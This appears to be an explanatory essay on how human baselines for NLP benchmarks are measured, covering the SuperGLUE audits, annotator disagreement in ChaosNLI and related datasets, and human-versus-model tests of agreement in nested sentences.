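The audit also criticises the use of different methods to combine people's answers. The human score on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, is the average of four scores between 79% and 82%. On at least six other tasks, it is the score of a majority vote. If five people each got 80% of the items right and their errors were independent, a majority vote would get 94%. The actual gain would be smaller because people tend to get the same items wrong.

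However, a modest gain in the human score on one task would have changed the ranking. DeBERTa's average over the eight tasks was half a point above the human average, a gap that four more points on a single task would close. People would therefore have tied with DeBERTa if they had scored 84 on WiC instead of 80, and with Vega v2 if they had scored 92.

A consistent method could also have lowered the human average, since scoring individuals on every task, as the WiC study did, would probably have reduced the other scores. Averaging individual scores is fairer if the claim is about a typical person, and voting is fairer if it is about several people pooling their answers.

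The audit suggests that low pay may have hurt human performance, particularly on ReCoRD, where workers earned $3.60 an hour. This is plausible, but no one tested it by varying the pay on a single task. Comparing scores across tasks can't isolate the effect of pay, because the best-paid workers also did tasks on which people find the answers fairly obvious, such as COPA.

### Wrong gold labels

Declerck and colleagues looked through the datasets for gold labels that seemed wrong. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is an "effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the gold answer is yes. A MultiRC item asks what factors cause changes in the motion of a moving object. The candidate answer "Mass of the object" is labeled true, while "The object's mass" is labeled false.

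Errors like these limit how high a careful reader can score. They lower scores especially on MultiRC, because half of the score depends on labelling every candidate answer to a question correctly, which no consistent reader could do for the question about motion.

A random labelling error lowers a system's score as much as a person's. Systems benefit only if the errors follow a pattern that systems can learn from the training data. Declerck and colleagues point out that systems can find such patterns and people can't, but they did not correct the labels and rescore both systems and people, which would show how much difference the errors make. They also don't estimate how common wrong labels are, although they describe one kind of problem in MultiRC as very frequent.

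Not all of their corrections are convincing. They object to CB labels that treat "I don't think they should abolish it" as contradicting "they should abolish it", because not believing something is different from believing the opposite. But in ordinary English, the first sentence usually means "I think they shouldn't abolish it". The crowdworkers scored 97 on CB, so its labels can't have confused them much.

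The audit also lists an RTE item whose premise mentions "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease". The hypothesis says that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease, and the gold label is "entailment". Declerck and colleagues consider this label wrong or at least highly misleading, though most readers who know what BSE stands for would probably accept it.

### Twenty-five people and six pairs of contexts

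The examples in WiC come from dictionaries and similar resources. Its makers assumed that such examples distinguish word senses clearly enough that annotators don't need definitions. To test this, the audit team asked 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022 to label six items.

| Word | Contexts | Gold label | Votes for same sense | Votes for different senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
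| line | "the line was dead" / "A dedicated line" | same | 11 | 14 |
| love | a mother's love / the theater as someone's first love | different | 9 | 16 |
| work | dough that does not work easily / "Work the phones" | different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | "Fall asleep" / "She fell to pieces" | same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | a depressing picture of life in Poland / no clear picture of himself | different | 18 | 7 |
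| take | taking sugar in coffee / taking a reading | different | 4 | 21 |

The majority disagreed with the gold label on "line", "fall" and "picture". Overall, 52% of the votes matched the gold labels, close to the 50% expected by chance. The votes were split even where the majority agreed with the gold label. More than a third of participants disagreed with it on "love" and "work".

This is good evidence that some WiC items have no clear answer, but not that most lack one. The audit doesn't describe the six as a random sample, and "line", "fall" and "picture" are also in its list of ambiguous or wrongly labelled items. On the 300 random items used for the official human score, annotators agreed with the gold label 80% of the time. None of the five top-ranked systems that the audit lists scored above 77.7% on WiC, so fine-tuned systems had not overtaken people on this task.

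### The human score on SQuAD

The audit found larger gaps on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset with questions about Wikipedia passages. By 2023, the best systems beat people by 8.3 points on the original version. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, they led by 4.1 points. Both figures use exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that differs from the reference by a word.

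In the original version of SQuAD, at least three crowdworkers answered each question. The human score measured how well one worker's answer matched the others, which were treated as correct. The workers earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. They had to select the shortest stretch of text that answered the question, but people can reasonably disagree about whether that is "1998" or "in 1998". A system trained on nearly 90,000 SQuAD questions can learn which form workers usually chose.

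The procedure also gave systems more chances than humans to be right. The official scoring accepts a system's answer if it matches any of the workers' answers, including the one set aside as the human prediction, whereas the human prediction had to match one of the others. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the method probably underestimates human performance. SQuAD 2.0 used a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question, which may partly explain the smaller gap there.

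Devlin and colleagues give the official human score on the original SQuAD as 91.2 F1. The well-prepared annotators in Miller and colleagues' experiment scored 95.1, nearly four points higher. Better preparation, different people and different scoring may all have contributed to the difference. The gap supports the audit's conclusion, but it doesn't show that people would match the best systems of 2023. Those systems were stronger than XLNet, which had equalled the annotators in Miller and colleagues' experiment.

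### A diagnostic score of −0.4

SuperGLUE also includes two diagnostic sets that don't count towards the average. One is a simplified version of the GLUE diagnostic set, in which small edits to a sentence change what follows from it. People scored 76.6 on a correlation measure where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Vega v2, at the top of the leaderboard, scored −0.4.

Vega v2, the top-ranked system, also scored 96.0% on RTE, which tests nearly the same skill as this diagnostic set, and under SuperGLUE's rules, entrants are supposed to use their RTE model for the diagnostic set. A model that good at RTE would be very unlikely to do no better than guessing here, so the result probably doesn't show that the system could not do inference at all beyond its training data.

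The other diagnostic set, Winogender, contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Its parity score is the percentage of pairs for which a system gives both sentences the same answer. Vega v2 scored 100.0, but Wang and colleagues warn that any system can get this score by giving the same answer to every item. One of their simple baselines, which averages word vectors and ignores word order, had the same two results as Vega v2, −0.4 and 100.0, and its accuracy on Winogender was 50%.

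The Vega v2 team most likely uploaded placeholder answers for the diagnostic sets, perhaps copied from a baseline. They had little reason to do otherwise, because these sets don't affect the ranking. The −0.4 is therefore not evidence about what Vega v2 could do. Neither is its perfect parity score, which the audit seems to include among the six results out of ten where systems outperformed people.

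The other four top systems in the audit's table scored between 67.8 and 72.9 on the inference diagnostic, four to nine points below people. The human score is based on 100 items, with an accuracy of 88%. The formula above gives a standard error of about 3 points of accuracy, or roughly 6.5 points on the correlation measure. People may well have been ahead, but the sample is too small to be confident.

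Shavrina and Malykh argued that the ordinary average is the wrong way to combine benchmark scores, and that by the geometric and harmonic means people were still ahead of DeBERTa in 2021. But the ranking changed because they included the diagnostic sets, not because they used a different average. With those sets included, the ordinary average also puts people first, by 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight tasks that count toward the SuperGLUE score, DeBERTa leads even by the geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1.

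### The risk of understating what models can do

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that language models are superhuman. They add that without a fair comparison, "we cannot even claim the opposite", that people are still better. The weaknesses they found make the human scores unreliable but don't show how much higher or lower those scores should be.

Some of their evidence against the systems also comes from older models. They argue that systems may be right for the wrong reasons, citing experiments by Niven and Kao and by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen. Those experiments tested BERT, which never came near the human score on SuperGLUE. The results show that a high benchmark score can depend on shortcuts, but not that DeBERTa's or Vega v2's scores did.

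*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) warned that researchers were responding to exaggerated claims about language models by citing failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones. Bowman looked at ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Anyone who weighed the weaknesses reported in these papers against the successes of newer models would therefore be comparing different systems.

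One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who automatically added misleading text to SQuAD passages. The best system they tested fell from 81 F1 on ordinary questions to 39 on the harder of two altered versions. The problem had shrunk by 2019, when the smaller versions of BERT and XLNet scored 64 and 69 on the same altered version, though XLNet still scored 20 points lower than it did on ordinary SQuAD. In 2020, researchers were still citing the 2017 result as a limitation of "current deep learning systems", in Linzen's words.

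Bowman also objects to using low scores on adversarial datasets such as ANLI to measure ability. The items are selected because a particular model got them wrong, so that model scores zero by design, and similar models also do badly. People sometimes disagree with the majority label, so the same method could produce a test on which a careful person scores zero.

Bowman argues that understating what models can do causes practical problems. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to believe researchers who insist that it doesn't understand language, and may then also ignore their warnings about its harms. People also can't prepare for the effects of more capable systems if they misjudge what existing ones can do.

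The same caution applies to the audit's figures for ChatGPT. In early 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.0 on COPA without examples in the prompt, and Declerck and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their study as "still far from human-level". GPT-3 had scored 92.0 on that task in 2020 with 32 examples, so the prompt or the scoring probably contributed at least as much to ChatGPT's low score as the model's ability did.

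The progress measured on SuperGLUE was real, despite the weaknesses of its human scores. On WSC, where people and systems answered the same 146 items, BERT got 94 right and DeBERTa got 140.

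## When people disagree about the right answer

The human baselines for MNLI and WiC are 92.4 and 80.0, so people quite often gave answers that the datasets count as wrong. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) lists three possible reasons. Annotators may label an item carelessly, the guidelines may be too vague to determine the label, or people may reasonably read the same text differently. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) calls genuine differences in judgment "human label variation" and objects that dataset makers usually treat them as noise to be minimised.

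One SNLI premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises. Of 100 people asked whether it follows that the person is falling to safety, 50 said yes and 50 said it was impossible to tell from the text.

### Fifty ratings per sentence pair

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether such splits are just noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and had 50 crowdworkers rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. Removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

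If people share one view of a pair and differ only by chance, their ratings should form a single bell curve. If opinion is divided, a mixture of two or more curves should fit better. The researchers fitted both kinds of model to some of the ratings and checked how well each predicted ten ratings they had set aside. Most pairs had one shared answer, but about 20% had a substantial second group. The mixtures rarely predicted the set-aside ratings worse than a single curve did, so the split in opinion on these pairs was stable. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

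Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found no sign that more context reduces disagreement. They were testing whether people disagree only because a short text leaves out details that each reader fills in differently. They showed people new items from Wikipedia as single words, as sentences or with a whole paragraph of context. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56, though some of that rise may be due to fatigue from reading longer texts.

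Seeing the picture doesn't clearly reduce disagreement either. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), five people judged each of 225 SNLI hypotheses, first against a photo's caption and later against the photo itself. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85. When the captions split people three to two, their average confidence was still 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 on unanimous items, so most of them evidently weren't guessing. The researchers chose items whose labels were likely to change with the photo, so the counts don't describe SNLI as a whole.

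### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Of these, 1,514 came from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, all chosen because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on the gold label. The other 1,532 came from αNLI, where people choose which of two hypotheses better explains how one event led to another. Workers had to pass an entrance test, and about one in ten of the items they then labeled was an easy one with a known answer, used to check their work.

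The most common label among the 100 new annotators differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items. In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators thought it didn't. The original five were an unlucky sample, so collecting more votes corrected the label, whereas for the parachute item it confirmed that annotators had no common view.

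These are the most disputed items in SNLI and MNLI. The changed labels make up only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets, although Nie and colleagues did not relabel the rest. On the disputed items, the choice of labels decides whether a model beats people:

| | SNLI, old labels (%) | SNLI, new labels (%) | MNLI, old labels (%) | MNLI, new labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 74.9 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 63.5 |
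| People (majority of another 100) | 77.5 | 94 | 66 | 86 |

With the same answers, RoBERTa scores 1.4 points higher than people on the old MNLI labels and 22 points lower on the new ones. The human scores come from 200 items per dataset, so the 1.4-point lead is well within sampling error. The new labels also favour people, because nearly the same procedure produced both the labels and the human answers.

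Nie and colleagues also compared the spread of human answers, P, with the probabilities that a model gave to the labels, Q. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance:

M = (P + Q) / 2

KL(P, M) = sum over the labels of P × log(P / M)

distance = √((KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M)) / 2)

Identical spreads have a distance of zero. The answers of two separate groups of 100 people were 0.06 apart on SNLI and 0.07 apart on MNLI. The closest of nine fine-tuned models was 0.22 from people's answers on SNLI and 0.31 on MNLI. Giving every label a probability of one third would have produced a distance of 0.30 on MNLI, slightly lower than any model's. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that BERT's probabilities matched human opinion poorly. These results are unsurprising because training rewarded the models for putting as much probability as possible on a single label.

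### How voting changes the human score

Suppose five people each have an 80% chance of labelling any item correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048

exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096

all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

majority right: 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

For the same answers, averaging the five individual scores gives a human baseline of 80%, while taking a majority vote gives 94.2%. A model that scores 88% is therefore above the averaged baseline but below the majority-vote one. SuperGLUE's human average mixes the two methods.

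The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent, which is false if people tend to miss the same items. The table compares three invented tests with two possible labels per item. On each, the average person agrees with the gold label 80% of the time.

| How people come to miss 20% of the items | One person (%) | Vote of 5 (%) | Vote of 101 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips, equally likely on every item | 80 | 94.2 | almost 100 |
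| Everyone is right on 60% of the items, and opinion splits evenly on the rest | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Everyone is right on 70% of the items, and only a third of people agree with the gold label on the rest | 80 | 76.3 | 70 |

On the second test, once we know that one person missed an item, the chance that the next person will miss it is 50%, not 20%. Voting removes random slips, but it can't settle an item on which people are evenly split, and it lowers the score when most people read an item differently from whoever set the gold label. Real datasets probably contain all these kinds of item. Nie and colleagues therefore concluded that collecting more votes could not clean up their data, and relied on the entrance test and the easy check items instead.

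### Beating people by predicting the majority

A model can exceed the human score on divided items without understanding them any better than people do. Suppose 60% of people would label an item "neutral" and 40% "entailment", and the gold label is the majority vote of five annotators. By the same arithmetic as before, that vote comes out as "neutral" 68% of the time. On many such items, the expected scores are:

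- 68% for a model that always gives the more popular label
- 57% for the majority vote of five new people
- 54% for one new person

The model scores higher than people because it always picks the most popular answer, while each person answers according to their own reading. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* warns that this could lead to misleading reports of superhuman performance.

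To score above 68%, a model would need information about the particular annotators, which it can learn during fine-tuning. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that models scored higher when the input included an identifier for the annotator, according to the blog post *Annotators vs. Tasks* (2022). The models could also recognise the most productive annotators from their examples. If the same few people produced much of both the training and the test data, learning their habits will improve a model's test score.

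Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's figures fit this explanation. BERT had learned from thousands of labels produced in the original way, while the new raters had seen none. On the 100 SNLI items, BERT matched the original labels 89% of the time, and the majority of the new raters matched them only 79% of the time. On MNLI, the figures were 82% and 71%. BERT scored higher than the raters on four of the five datasets and far lower on RTE. The comparison is rough, because the new raters used a slider and the researchers converted its positions into labels afterwards.

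### Current models on the same items

Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on ChaosNLI. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, they report how often each model gave the label that most of the 100 people had chosen.

| | SNLI (%) | MNLI (%) | αNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned (2020) | 78.7 | 63.5 | 83.7 |
| Average of 32 prompted models (2026) | 81.2 | 66.0 | 90.6 |
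| Best of the 32 | 85.3 | 72.0 | 93.5 |
| People (majority of another 100) | 94 | 86 | 97 |

On the disputed SNLI and MNLI items, the average model of 2026 is only 2.5 points better than RoBERTa was. This probably understates what current models can do, because the prompt named the three labels without defining them, whereas people had read definitions, seen examples and practised. A model that takes "entailment" in its strict logical sense would answer differently from people who were asked whether a statement was "definitely correct".

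Li and colleagues also measured how well the 32 models' answers together reproduced the spread of human opinion. For each item, they calculated the error as the sum of the squared differences between the share of models and the share of people choosing each label. On MNLI, the expected error for m randomly chosen people is about 0.454 / m. The 32 models had an error of 0.197, so together they matched human opinion about as well as 0.454 / 0.197 = 2.3 people would. The equivalent number of people was 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for αNLI.

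The models tended to make the same errors. All 32 disagreed with the human majority on 38 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote scored 68.6% on MNLI, lower than the best single model's score.

Letting a model reason before it answers only partly helps it match the spread of human opinion. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave seven open models one another's written reasoning on ChaosNLI. On the MNLI items, which model had written the reasoning explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 9% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched the spread of human answers, which depended mostly on which model was answering. Reasoning usually brought the probabilities somewhat closer to human opinion, but it mainly determined which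 answer the model ranked first.

Training on problems with one checkable answer may make models worse at predicting human disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared models trained this way with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The tasks were detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and choosing between chatbot answers. On the items people disagreed about most, the models trained on checkable answers predicted the split in human answers better than the ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions, so the training is a more likely cause of the gap than the reasoning.

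Models also disagree with people more often where people disagree among themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, in the more reliable of the text-labelling studies it covers, 13 models' agreement with a person whose labels had been set aside averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

### Other ways to score, and what they cost

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend scoring models against the whole spread of human answers, as do Nie and colleagues. A model then gets credit when its probabilities reflect both readings of the parachute item. This method requires many labels per item. Five are too few, because five annotators will still split three to two about a quarter of the time on an item where 80% of people agree. ChaosNLI took a month to collect, and at up to 50 cents for ten items, annotators' pay came to as much as $23,000.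 The spread also includes any careless answers that get past the checks, so a model scores higher if it predicts those too. A single person gives one answer per item, which can't be compared with a model's probabilities, so the human baseline has to come from a second group of people.

Reporting unanimous items separately is cheaper. In ChaosNLI, the accuracy of fine-tuned models fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. An overall score would not show this drop. But the method discards hard items that still have a right answer. It also favours people over models if the people being scored are the ones whose agreement determines which items count, as in the GLUE study. Using one group of annotators to choose the items and scoring another would reduce that advantage, but both groups would have to be paid.

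Dataset makers can also publish every individual answer instead of only the majority label. This takes little extra work if they have already collected the answers, and it lets others calculate an average, a vote or a spread. Others must still choose which of these to compare with a model, and three to five answers per item are too few to estimate the spread well. Individual records also let others check whether annotators give the same answer when asked the same question again. In 2021, Hashimoto, Bernstein and their colleagues used this consistency to separate stable opinions from noise before scoring classifiers.

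### When there is one right answer

Many questions have a single right answer even when people disagree. For example, if the managers helped the senators, it doesn't follow that the senators helped the managers. On HANS, which consists of items like this, crowdworkers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. It would be wrong to count the crowdworkers' errors as legitimate disagreement. Declerck and colleagues also found gold labels in SuperGLUE that are simply wrong.

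For NLI, the dispute is partly about what the label means. Under an influential 2006 definition, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Human opinion then determines the answer, and an even split is information about the item that a single label leaves out. Other researchers wanted stricter rules about which inferences count. These would make more answers clearly right or wrong, but annotators would need training, and the task would be less like ordinary reading.

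When a question has one right answer, a model can also score higher than people because it is right more often. Suppose there are two labels and each person is independently right 80% of the time. Two people then agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the items, while a perfect model agrees with each of them on 80%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) make the same point with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. A model that agrees with annotators more than they agree with one another may therefore be giving the right answers, or it may only be predicting the answers most people give.

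Telling genuine variation from error requires evidence about why people chose their labels. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators relabeled 500 MNLI items and explained each label, then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid for its label. The researchers count a label with a valid explanation as genuine variation and one without as an error. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reuses the data, the second round took place two months later and hid who had written each explanation. The annotators made 7,732 judgments in that round. GPT-4 was the best automatic method the researchers tried for finding the errors, but it did worse than people.

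## A grammar test where people were trained and models were not

GLUE's annotators practised on 20 items per task, while models trained on as many as 393,000. In a series of grammar tests that began in 2020, people had the advantage because they got instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the test sentences. The researchers concluded that people handle nested sentences better than models do, but a re-examination in 2023 cast doubt on that conclusion.

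### One clause inside another

An English verb has to match its subject in number, as in "the man holds" and "the men hold". Matching them is harder when one subject and its verb come between another subject and its verb. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". The outer pair is "keys" and "are", and the inner pair is "man" and "holds". Errors are most likely when the nouns differ in number, as when "cabinet" becomes "cabinets" and the singular "man" has a plural noun on either side.

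To test a model, the researchers give it the words before a verb and compare the probabilities it assigns to the verb's two forms, such as "holds" and "hold". The model is right if it assigns the correct form the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

The original experiment was in Italian. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested an LSTM network that had learned from about 80 million words of Wikipedia. The network handled the outer verb adequately. It did worse than chance on the inner verb when one subject was singular and the other plural, and a phrase like "near the cabinet" separated the inner subject from its verb. It usually made the inner verb agree with the outer subject.

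The researchers had predicted this failure from the network's internal workings. Only a few of its 1,300 units carried a subject's grammatical number over a long distance, and in 20 such networks, switching off two units lowered average accuracy with plural subjects to about chance. Once the outer subject occupied these units, the network could not reliably track the inner one.

Sixty-one psychology students, all native Italian speakers, judged 540 sentences over two sessions of about 45 minutes. The words appeared one at a time, each for a quarter of a second. The researchers told the students that some sentences would contain errors and asked them to press a key as soon as they noticed one. After each sentence, the students also marked it as correct or incorrect. Each session started with 40 practice sentences that covered every sentence type in the test but used different words. After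 every answer, the screen displayed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad...").

The students also found the inner verb harder than the outer one. In the hardest condition, they scored only marginally above chance (p = 0.028).

Even that result is uncertain, because 50% is a doubtful baseline for people on this task. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had an agreement error, and the rest were fillers that could contain other errors. If most fillers contained errors, a student could have learned from the feedback that most sentences were wrong, and then caught more than half of the agreement errors by guessing "incorrect" more than half the time.

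The 2022 study tested newer models in English, including four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. The models made few errors on the inner verb in sentences without the phrase "near the cabinet". With the phrase added, GPT-2 fell below chance when a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. RoBERTa also fell below chance in the reverse case. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that these models process grammar in a brittle way compared with people. But the study tested no new people, so it compared models reading English with students reading Italian. The researchers also tried two Italian models, which failed even on the shorter sentences and had probably had too little training.

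### Giving the model some practice

When Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues considered whether their comparison was fair, they pointed out that their network had processed more words than a child hears in three years, and that deeply nested sentences are rare both in Wikipedia and in everyday language. These points address how much language the network and people had encountered, but not how well each was prepared for this particular task.

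Andrew Lampinen took up the second question in a 2023 paper, *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Lampinen tested DeepMind's Chinchilla on the same task, putting several example sentences before each test item to substitute for the students' training. Chinchilla then did better than the students, even in the hardest conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, add that it succeeded on sentences nested more deeply than any the students had read.

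Lampinen also re-analysed the students' answers. Even after the practice sentences, the students seem to have been near chance the first few times they saw a difficult structure, so their above-chance result may depend partly on what they learned during the test.

The new experiment changed both the model and the prompt, so better pretraining may explain part of the improvement over GPT-2. Size alone is unlikely to explain it, since GPT-3 is far larger than GPT-2 and did no better than chance in the same condition. The result also does not change the conclusion about the Italian LSTM, whose errors researchers traced to a specific limit inside the network. No one has shown that a few examples would remove that limit.

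### Competence and performance

Linguists have long distinguished what a person knows about a language (competence) from what the person does with it on a given occasion (performance). A fluent speaker who knows the relevant grammar may still lose track of a long sentence because of limited memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines. A machine may fail because it lacks an ability or because a superficial obstacle keeps it from showing that ability.

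Firestone takes the idea from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float. This suggests that they know something about gravity but are too clumsy to show it with their hands. To compare species fairly, psychologists try to remove such obstacles. Firestone proposes three ways to do this for people and machines, with examples mostly from image recognition.

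One way to make the comparison fairer is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a filter resembling the human retina in front of the classifiers, the changes needed to mislead them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly. The grammar test favoured the models in one respect, because the students saw each word for a quarter of a second and had to remember it, while GPT-2 could draw on all the earlier words at once.

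Another approach is to give people a machine's limitation. Image classifiers that must pick from a fixed list of labels sometimes label a pattern of noise as a crossword puzzle, and the restriction helps explain why. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. The equivalent in the grammar test would be to give the students no instructions, practice or feedback. Lampinen's look at their early answers comes closest, although the students gave those answers after 40 practice sentences.

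Firestone's remaining method is to give each side a version of the task that suits it, even if the versions differ. Experimenters reward rats with water and children with stickers, because the same reward would not motivate both. Lampinen's prompts follow this approach by giving the model examples to process, since it can't take part in a practice session with a keyboard.

A fair comparison can also confirm a difference. Researchers tested whether nine image networks could tell if two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. All nine performed at or near chance, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape was inside another. Firestone could find nothing in the test conditions that favored people and would explain the gap, and took it as a sign of a real difference between people and those networks.

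### Asking for a judgment and reading the probabilities

The way researchers collect a model's answer can also hide an ability. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two methods on six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In one grammar task, the direct method checked whether a model gave a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". The other method showed the model both sentences and asked which was better English.

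The direct method nearly always did at least as well. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. When the researchers asked for a judgment, models did better choosing between two sentences than judging one alone. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar, because answering also requires the ability to report on it. Their prompts contained no examples, so the study doesn't show how much examples would narrow the gap.

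*Language Models as Models of Language* describes a 2023 study by Dentella and colleagues, who asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models were only somewhat better than chance and tended to answer "yes". In 2024, Hu and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that models assigned on the same material, and the models scored at or near the maximum on most kinds of sentence. The exception was nested sentences, on which people were also near chance. Dentella's group objected that Hu's method doesn't allow a fair comparison either, because nobody can measure equivalent probabilities in a person.

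The objection has some merit for the nested-sentence tests too, because the models may have failed for lack of preparation. Their failures can't be due to the problem that Hu and Levy identified, since researchers read the models' probabilities directly. The students had to answer in a harder way, by making an explicit judgment within a second and a half.

### Standards shaped around people

Millière and Rathkopf use the nested-sentence case to illustrate what they call anthropocentric bias, judging models by human standards without a good reason. One form, "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when the cause may be a confusing task or too little computation before the answer. The other, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a model's success because it reaches the answer differently from people. For example, a network that had learned a general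 method of addition would be competent at addition even if no person adds that way.

They don't recommend always giving models the benefit of the doubt. A network that had only memorised a table of sums would not be competent, and models can be right for the wrong reasons, as BERT was on the argument task. But they complain that researchers regularly look for hidden causes of a model's success and seldom do the same for its failure.

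*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* also warns against "anthropofabulation," its term for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. The nested sentences are a good example, because someone who assumes that people apply the rules of grammar at any depth will expect much better performance than the students' results support.

Some linguists do not think the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. A person who misreads a nested sentence can often get it right with more time. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that we have no reason to think more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences. Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, wrote in 2023 that for these models "further time and resources are of no use".

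Later evidence counts against this. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, varied how much 13 models could reason before answering questions about difficult sentences. More reasoning improved the accuracy of eight models on doubly nested sentences, with a gain of 33 points for the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen 3. Three did worse and two stayed the same. A defender of Katzir's view could reply that writing out steps is a different activity from reading a sentence, but each model's weights were the same under both conditions, so the lower score did not fully measure what the model could do.

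### Whether examples teach or reveal

One objection to Lampinen's result is that the examples may have taught Chinchilla how to handle nested sentences instead of revealing an ability it already had. Hu and Levy acknowledge that models can learn from examples in a prompt, and in experiments by Tang and colleagues, OPT did pick up a meaningless cue from four examples.

A handful of sentences can't teach English grammar from nothing, though. To use them, the model must already distinguish singular from plural and connect verbs with their subjects. The examples could show that the inner verb goes with the inner noun, which might be enough to stop the model from matching that verb to the outer noun. Whether that teaches the model an ability or reveals one it already had depends partly on how those terms are defined. Chinchilla's success with deeper nesting than in the human test suggests a general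 ability, but it doesn't show how much of that ability the model used before it was given the examples.

A better test uses examples that explain the task without containing the difficult structure. Amouyal and colleagues did this with 31 models. One of their sentences is "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by the question "Who did the student like?" (the teacher). People had two practice items and then answered a question about a single sentence, so they couldn't improve during the test. GPT-5 can't run without reasoning, so the table gives its results at the low reasoning setting.

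| Type of sentence | People (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nested clauses | 32.3 | 90 | 98 |
| Two similar nouns ("The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain") | 36.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Several negations ("No head injury is too trivial to be ignored") | 28.0 | 63 | 83 |
| Misleading at first reading ("The chef hired last month worked overtime"), four types | 25.8 | 59 | 47 |

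GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 could evidently interpret doubly nested sentences without an example of one in the prompt. This is good evidence against the teaching explanation for 2025 models, but it doesn't rule that explanation out for Chinchilla, an older model that did a different task. The human scores are low partly because people saw each word for 0.4 seconds, couldn't look back, and had five seconds to answer.

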